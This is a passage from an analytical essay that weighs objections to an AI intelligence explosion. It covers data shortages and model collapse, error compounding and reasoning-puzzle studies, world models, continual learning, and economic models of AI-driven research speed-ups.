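One way to get more text is to have models write it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's systems were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Many people doubt that this text is useful because of model collapse, in which training on model output makes later models worse.

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that the output became more uniform and less realistic. Rare cases disappear first, according to KubeDojo's *The Data Exhaustion Limit*. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor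 never learns about the disease, and later models can't learn about it from the successor's text.

The disease can't disappear in this way if developers add the new text to the old instead of replacing it. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and generated text reduced the damage. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that the collapse results don't apply to real training, because no developer throws away every human document and trains on random model output. A person who picks the best of 1,024 answers also adds up to 10 bits of information that the model didn't supply. Generated text can also store the results of computation. For example, a language model trained on Stockfish's chess games learns moves that would otherwise take a long search to find.

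These replies show that generated text needn't do harm, but they don't show that it can replace human writing. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed, with good results mainly in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the output. DeepSeek removed automatically generated pages from the web text it used for V4.

### What developers do instead

Developers have also learned to get more out of human text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tested training models on the same text repeatedly. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the results, repetition can make up for losing as much as 75% of the text, though each further pass helps less. Filtering also helps. In one experiment they cite, the best results came from keeping about 10% of the raw web text, and the rest added nothing. Some developers rewrite good material. *Kimi K2* (Kimi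 Team, 2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that the company rephrased factual passages and turned mathematical ones into something like a student's notes.

Paying people to write ordinary text would cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies pay for rarer material instead. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

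Much of this money buys simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, which take a lot of skilled labour to build. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes a supplier whose engineers each spend about a week building an environment to correct one observed failure. Peter McIntyre, who runs another supplier, told Transformer that his company needs experts in attacking AI systems and that only a limited number are available to hire. If suppliers go too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop". *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that developers use benchmarks to find weaknesses in their models, so the data they create may suit the format of the benchmarks better than real work.

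Developers still have plenty of general text. The shortage is now of good examples of particular skills, and developers have to fill many of these gaps one at a time.

### Forethought's four bottlenecks

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the most thorough recent treatment, separates three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little of a familiar kind of data, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the examples show the right skill but not at a high enough level. A shortage of coverage means the skill is missing altogether. For example, a dataset could contain thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

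Forethought considers whether any of four possible bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion driven by better software, with the number of chips roughly fixed.

One objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. Forethought replies that AI would first become superhuman at AI research and then invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both games, so a good method could carry over to new work even when a trained model doesn't. Companies could then collect the examples quickly, since 1,000 people in an occupation who recorded their work for four months would produce over 300 years of experience.

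Another objection is that past progress relied on exponentially growing datasets, and that this growth can't continue. Forethought answers that better software gets the same ability from less data and computing power, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. This is a good answer to the concern about the quantity of data. Whether the experiments would run short of computing power is a separate question about link 3.

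The remaining two bottlenecks are harder to dismiss, and Forethought accepts that both would slow progress. Human-derived data stops helping once AI is better than the people who produced it. Developers now improve data quality by selecting the best human work or paying for more of it, but a superhuman AI researcher couldn't improve by copying human researchers. It would have to make its own examples, by thinking for much longer than usual or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

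Newly invented techniques also have no literature. Models can use today's methods because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI invents a replacement, there may be only one description of it. A human expert could learn from that, but a model that needs many varied examples might not. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. To avoid this, it could write thousands of examples of the new technique in use, extra work that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

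### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought argues that a data shortage would slow every step, but the steps would still get shorter. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A data shortage might stretch these steps to six months and a month and a half. Both would take 50% longer, but the second would still take a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

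The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a data shortage slows every step by the same factor. Suppose three steps would take four, two and one months without a shortage. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take six, three and one and a half months, and progress still accelerates. But if the factor doubles each time, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step takes six months and progress no longer accelerates.

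Forethought expects a constant handicap because no step above human level can use human examples, so later steps lose nothing more. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that making better examples takes the same effort each time. Checking them could get harder. A proof checker handles a brilliant proof as easily as a dull one, but confirming that a research plan is better than any expert's might take months. The handicap from new techniques could also grow, since most of the existing literature still applies after one invention, but very little of it might after ten. Forethought expects better learning methods to solve this problem early on, so its conclusion depends heavily on AI finding them.

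The argument also starts from an intelligence explosion already under way. Forethought thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, especially if reinforcement learning on one task continues to do little to improve performance on others. A sceptic could accept the whole analysis and still expect a long wait before the explosion begins.

### Learning from less

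People are far more sample-efficient than current models, meaning they need much less data to learn a skill. Educating Silicon estimates that a 20-year-old has encountered about 200 million tokens of language. Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because they also learn by seeing and doing, and evolution shaped their brains. A language model also learns about far more subjects than any person does. Even so, the human brain shows that a much more efficient learner is possible.

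It doesn't show that AI will discover one quickly. Forethought suggests several routes, including better training algorithms, practice material generated from a few real examples, and models that learn more flexibly from their input without retraining. But it admits that nobody knows how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but don't know how much of this comes from better use of data.

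Tom Reed thinks much of the gain came from better data rather than better algorithms, and Forethought accepts that this is plausible. If so, the trend that forecasters extrapolate partly reflects developers collecting the best human work, which would no longer be enough for more capable AI.

Reed's main objection is that efficiency doesn't help where the data doesn't exist. He argues that for most jobs, the training text describes the work but doesn't record anyone doing it, as if AlphaZero had studied chess commentary without seeing any games. Programming is the major exception, because the code itself is on the internet. Reed thinks simulations can't supply the missing data, because nobody knows how real customers, voters or opponents will react until they do. AI would have to work throughout the economy to learn from it.

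Forethought agrees that AI will need real data but expects a small amount to be enough. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, even though many firms would be reluctant to share their records. Reed told Transformer that gathering such data would take much longer. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round of training would fail and repeated attempts would add years.

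Reed's argument is strongest for work whose results take a long time to appear, such as testing whether a drug slows ageing. It is weaker for office work, where a month of records contains thousands of decisions and many of their results. Forethought's point about learning methods also somewhat weakens Reed's argument. A method that worked on many very different digital tasks would have a good chance of working on the next job too, although no one has built such a method yet.

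### How much of the objection survives

The claim that a shortage of text will cap AI's ability looks wrong. Developers have probably not used up the supply, and models have improved enormously while their training sets grew fairly slowly. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (late 2023) makes a better argument for a cap. It imagines a physics student who reaches the limits of current knowledge after 20 textbooks and gains little from another 180, because they contain hardly any new knowledge. It argues that AI would level off near human ability for the same reason.

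That is a good reason to doubt that pretraining alone leads to superintelligence. But physicists discover things that aren't in their textbooks, and current models have gone beyond the published literature in mathematics by trying ideas and checking them. In physics or medicine, checking an idea often means running an experiment, which takes time for people and machines alike.

The weaker claim has much better support. Data shortages already make some skills slow and expensive to train, and they help explain why AI is so much better at mathematics and code than at jobs that nobody has recorded step by step. Even Forethought expects the shortages to slow an intelligence explosion. The size of the delay is much less certain. Forethought's limit of a doubling is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Transformer describes sceptics who expect the necessary discoveries to take five years,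 20 years or longer.

A direct test would be to give a model a job unlike anything in its training, with the records and supervision a new employee would get, and count the weeks until it does the job as well as the employee. If a model could do this for many different jobs, the objection would be weak, except that models would still have to wait for slow experiments. If teaching a model each new skill still requires experts and a simulated workplace specific to that skill at the end of 2027, the shortage of data will be a strong reason to doubt the earliest predicted dates for superintelligence.

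## Whether reasoning errors set a ceiling for language models

Critics of link 2 argue that the design of language models limits what they can do, which would mean that more training data wouldn't help much. They say that small mistakes multiply over a long answer, that reasoning collapses on hard puzzles, and that a system that predicts text never learns how the world that the text describes works. Many add that a model stops learning when its training ends. These arguments are independent, and some have held up much better than others.

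### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

A language model is autoregressive, which means that it writes one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun argues that this dooms it on long answers. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and the model can never get back on track. An answer of *n* steps is then right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

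At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training lowers the error rate per step but only delays the failure. The chance of success falls to half after about 70 steps at a 1% error rate, and after about 700 steps at 0.1%.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: every step is equally likely to go wrong, errors are independent, and the model never corrects an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

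Some steps are probably riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few important tokens, while most of the others are nearly automatic. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 real decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest is safe, the model gets the answer right 82% of the time.

Errors aren't independent either, but this can make failure more likely than LeCun's formula implies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best of a group of open models fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

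When Sinha and colleagues then put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of errors makes another error more likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses a related problem, exposure bias, in which one wrong token corrupts the input for everything after it. But in Sinha and colleagues' test, earlier mistakes had little effect on models that reasoned in writing before they answered. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for the next best model.

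The most important assumption is that the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, but then has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the mistake. As the task gets longer, the share of time the model is on track levels off at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula of this kind fits real systems better than LeCun's, but reports no results.

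Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) provide a more dramatic demonstration in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

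Their system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, and told it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, since these were more often wrong, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, its chance of winning by a lead of *k* votes is

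*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For example, with *p* at 99% and a lead of four, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, so a million-step task succeeds about 99% of the time. This takes only about four votes per step. Without voting, the chance of success would be practically zero. The real system finished the puzzle without error.

The claim that errors must eventually ruin any long answer is therefore false. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines and has passed several proof checkers, is also evidence against it. LeCun still objects, as Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, that written reasoning is "a very, very inefficient way" of getting a model to approach reasoning, but its efficiency can improve.

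The weaker form of the argument holds up because uncaught errors still compound. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and the wrong answers differ from sample to sample. Ten drafts of a business plan may all contain the same false assumption, and no two will match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer. Suppose a check catches 90% of a model's errors, which cuts *e* from 1% to 0.1%. The model now completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. LeCun would be right about an important part of the work if success on long research projects, as graded by experts, fell exponentially with length while success on checkable tasks of the same length held steady.

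### Apple's puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi became a standard test of language models because of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. The study tested models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. The other three were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. A program checked every move. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and up to 64,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer.

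Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. On Hanoi, reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the method for solving Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same size. Strangely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi but went wrong after about four moves of a river crossing that takes 11.

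The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen made three main criticisms:

- **Output limits.** A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. Some models also stopped early and explained that they didn't want to make the answer too long.
- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the river crossing has no solution, yet models scored zero for not finding one.
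- **The format of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves 15-disk Hanoi instead of a list of moves, several models did very well.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that Lawsen was right about the river-crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, along with Hanoi above 12 disks. But output limits can't explain why accuracy collapsed at eight disks, since that puzzle takes only 255 moves. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before the limit and suggested that they had chosen to stop. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually made their first wrong move after about 40 moves, which stopping early wouldn't explain.

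The program test was small, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because code for Hanoi is in many textbooks, but it does show that the models had access to the method. Shojaee and colleagues object that letting a model use tools hides whether it can reason, much as allowing software would defeat the purpose of an exam on doing integrals by hand. That objection is fair if the question is what happens inside the model. For superintelligence, what the model can do with its tools matters more, because it will still have access to them.

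A retest by Raju and Netrapalli (2026), *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, supports a different explanation of the collapse. They asked three models from 2025 for the opening moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They labelled the disks at random, so that no model could reproduce a memorised solution, and gave a simple rule for choosing each disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer. The same happened on longer versions of other repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list.

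Raju and Netrapalli blame attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the next one. In their account, a model gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, this noise builds up over a long text, and the model makes a mistake once the noise passes a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the chance of getting a task of length *c* entirely right is

1 − exp(−1 ÷ (*rc*²))

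where *r* measures the noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 30, 63% at 100 and 11% at 300. LeCun's formula, set to give the same 63% at 100, would give 87% at 30 and 25% at 300. Accumulating noise therefore produces a plateau followed by a steep drop, which is easy to mistake for a sudden failure to reason. The researchers found that formulas like LeCun's fitted their data poorly, and theirs fitted most tasks well. They could also reduce the errors. Labelling each digit in a multiplication with its place helped a cheaper model beat a stronger one that had the ordinary prompt.

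Apple's argument is now much weaker. Its Hanoi results are real, but they mostly show that models, like people, are unreliable at long, repetitive work without tools. Meyerson and colleagues got a small model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks by changing the system around it. Random errors over a long text don't explain the failures on an 11-move river crossing, though. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that models had seen few examples of that puzzle, and failing for that reason would be a more serious weakness. Giving the best current models short, unfamiliar puzzles that have been confirmed to be solvable would test this. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models directly on Apple's four puzzles, and the models made substantial progress only on the blocks, but this reveals little about models many times larger.

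### Whether predicting text yields a model of the world

LeCun's broader objection is that most information in the real world is far harder to predict than language. He made this argument in Seoul in October 2026, as 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. The strong form of this objection is that a text predictor learns which words go together but nothing about the things they describe.

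An experiment with the board game Othello gave early evidence against the strong form. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a second, simpler network to identify, from the first model's internal activity, whether each square was empty or which colour held it. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model had built a representation of the board and used it to predict moves. However, Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, which makes it much simpler than the real world.

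A model can also make good predictions from an inaccurate map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained a model on routes through Manhattan and reconstructed the street map implied by the routes it generated. That map contained physically impossible streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. The model had apparently learned many local regularities that work on most trips but don't form a consistent map of the city.

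Larger models are similarly uneven. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on situations whose true state the researchers knew. Claude Opus 4.6 misreported what was in front of it 3.7% of the time, but made errors on 20.1% of questions about cause and effect, which require working out what would happen next. With extended reasoning, the first error rate fell to 1.7% and the second rose to 25.2%. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible events. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the exact numbers are out of date.

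Evidence from LeCun's own side supports only part of his case. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), whose figures match the study by LeCun and Balestriero that Cadot covered, measures how closely a text model's representation of which things are alike matches that of a model trained on images. A text model with 109 million parameters matched better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion. The small model learns to predict an internal representation of a text instead of its next word, so the result favours LeCun's training method over next-word prediction. But the small model also trained on text alone, which counts against the idea that text contains too little about the world. The comparison also doesn't test whether a model can predict physical events, such as what happens when a glass falls off a table.

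The strong form of the objection is refuted, because text prediction can produce a working model of at least some worlds. It is still unknown whether it can produce one accurate and coherent enough for unfamiliar physical situations. If newer language models keep getting a fifth of causal questions wrong while they improve at everything else, LeCun's case for a different design will look much stronger. A language model that could plan a robot's work in an unfamiliar house would be strong evidence against his case.

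### Learning after training

Richard Sutton's complaint that models stop learning when training ends is an accurate description, because a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. It can learn a new format or rule from examples in its context (the text it is currently working with), but it loses what it learned when that text is gone.

Updating the parameters continually is an obvious solution, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters support many skills, so changes that improve one can damage others. *RADE* (2026) describes methods that protect the parameters most important to old skills, but argues that much of what people call continual learning shouldn't involve changing parameters. A customer's new address, for instance, belongs in a record that someone can correct or delete. Models can also reveal text they have memorised, which is another reason not to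 train them on everything users type.

Developers have therefore relied on longer contexts and on external memory, which lets a system store notes and retrieve the relevant ones later. Both help, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that neither replaces learning. Longer contexts run into a bottleneck on very long tasks. Stored notes go out of date, poor ones accumulate, and the system increasingly retrieves the wrong ones, so it also needs a good way to discard notes. *LiveMem* (2026) compares such memory to a notepad. A new surgeon with an excellent notepad still has to practise, because reading about an operation doesn't develop the physical skill to perform it. In late 2026 researchers still had no systematic way to decide which information to store in a model's parameters, keep as notes or discard.

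This objection is still open, although memory has weakened it. Its strong form, that a model with fixed parameters can never do superhuman work, already fails in mathematics. Developers also train new models every few months, and these can learn from the failures of earlier ones. But an employee can learn from a mistake the same afternoon, and the models' slower pace is a handicap in jobs where every workplace is different. To measure this handicap, researchers could leave an agent in the same job for six months, without anyone updating its model or instructions, and count how often it repeats mistakes that colleagues have already corrected.

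## Whether AI progress can speed itself up

Link 3 is the claim that AI will speed up AI research. Many engineers share Cegłowski's doubt about self-improving networks and ask what the mechanism would be. The strong form of this objection is that there is no way for good models to lead to runaway improvement. A weaker form is that AI does help build better AI, but the effect is too small to compound because research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

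### The proposed loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to the workforce again.

A model could help speed up AI progress without modifying itself. It might write a faster program for a common calculation, filter training text better or design new practice tasks, and the company would use the result in its next model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. The gain is tiny, but it is an example of the mechanism that, according to the strong objection, doesn't exist.

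Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate how many researchers a company could run on the chips it already has. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day:

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

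Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that the models are as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's. They also concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

AI already does part of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

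### When a loop runs away

A simple model shows what separates a useful loop from a runaway one. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let *R* be all the research effort that has ever gone into it. Then

*S* = *R*ʳ

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of *R*. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort applied each month grows in proportion to *S*.

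To double *S*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Here are the results if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

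| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Research gets harder in every row. Even when *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much effort as the last, but progress accelerates because the workforce has doubled. The dispute is therefore about whether *r* is above or below 1, and for how long.

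### Where estimates of r come from

Researchers estimate *r* from historical data. Over a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, *r* is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly these figures.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people publishing papers in three areas of AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Counting authors is a crude method because the result depends on which neighbouring fields the researcher includes.

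Software efficiency is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of its growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, the lowest figure gives an *r* of about 0.4 and the highest gives 2.1.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their model adds λ, which measures how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. They set λ to 1.40, so doubling the researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by 2.6. Economists usually assume that the rate would at most double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years if λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, so this assumption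 affects the date more than the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some inventions help only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. In a software explosion, the computing power for training would stay fixed, so advances that depend on larger models would stop helping.

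The correction could be large enough to reverse the result. If half of the past growth rate in software efficiency depended on growing compute, *r* would fall by half, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, and progress would fade. The true share is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found ideas that suit large models because they were building large models. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for other ideas. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make the true *r* higher.

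### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence will grow ever faster until it is far beyond ours.

Like Dan Williams, he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops, and his example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

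He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip researchers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but by the end this took about eighteen times as much research effort.

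The chip example supports Thorstad's claim about difficulty, but not his conclusion. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while annual effort doubled about four times, which gives an *r* of around 5. If chips had done all the research on better chips, their progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. The comparison is rough, partly because the effort included equipment as well as people, and it doesn't give the value of *r* for AI. But it shows that falling research productivity alone can't rule out an explosion.

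Bottlenecks are a stronger reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this problem in a model of AI research where some tasks still need people. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. With more copies alone, the tasks that need people would still limit progress, so a sustained explosion would require AI to keep taking over those tasks.

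Thorstad's next reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1. But a software explosion wouldn't need smaller transistors, and nobody knows how much better software could get on existing chips.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This argument is weak because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Each 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The feedback loop depends on how much research a better model gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

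Thorstad argues against a more ambitious claim than the one that matters here. The advocates he quotes expect machines to exceed us by as much as we exceed mice, or by several orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously obstruct research "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might require only research of that kind.

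### Chollet's comparison with science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a related argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He noted that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools and knowledge to make more. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet he judged that physics, mathematics and medicine had advanced at a fairly steady pace for decades. His explanation was that easy discoveries come first, large fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

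The loop would fail if AI made only steady progress from exponentially growing effort. Each doubling of effort would then add a fixed amount to *S* instead of multiplying it, so *r* would sink towards zero. But AI software efficiency has instead roughly tripled each year, and each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, even if a historian would consider the invention behind it minor.

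The feedback in science is also much weaker, because a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while Chan and colleagues think a fully automated AI workforce could grow as much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains. Chollet's example is good evidence that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, but it comes from a system in which output hardly affected the number of researchers.

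Mathematics no longer fits his pattern. He thought it was advancing no faster than it had a century earlier, which is hard to maintain after the proofs of autumn 2026. Unlike most mathematics, however, AI research also needs a large supply of chips for experiments.

### Whether experiments run out of chips

Having twice as many researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips. How much it helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

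*F* = [*γK*^ρ + (1 − *γ*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *γ* sets how much weight compute gets. If σ is 0.5, *γ* is one half and *K* stays at 1, the formula reduces to

*F* = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/*L*)

As *L* grows, 1/*L* approaches 0 and *F* approaches 2, so even an unlimited number of researchers would get only twice as much done as the original team. This table compares three values of *σ*, again with *γ* at one half.

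| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.8 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps effective research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that a software explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. They find this fairly implausible. But the cap can be high: at a σ of 0.8, the same chips would support up to 16 times as much effective effort.

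To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards chips, as expected if chips can easily replace people. This gave a σ of 2.58, which implies no cap.

But experiments need to be larger as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

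The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A constant error in the assumed ratio would have little effect on the results, but if the true ratio changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong.

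Whether AI progress can speed itself up depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Scaling laws show that small tests can sometimes predict how large models will behave, and AI researchers might get better at making these predictions. They might also find that their best ideas behave differently in large models. The number of chips needn't stay fixed for long either, because a company with better AI can earn more and buy more of them. A shortage of training data could also slow this feedback loop, but probably wouldn't stop it.

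### How quickly the loop can turn

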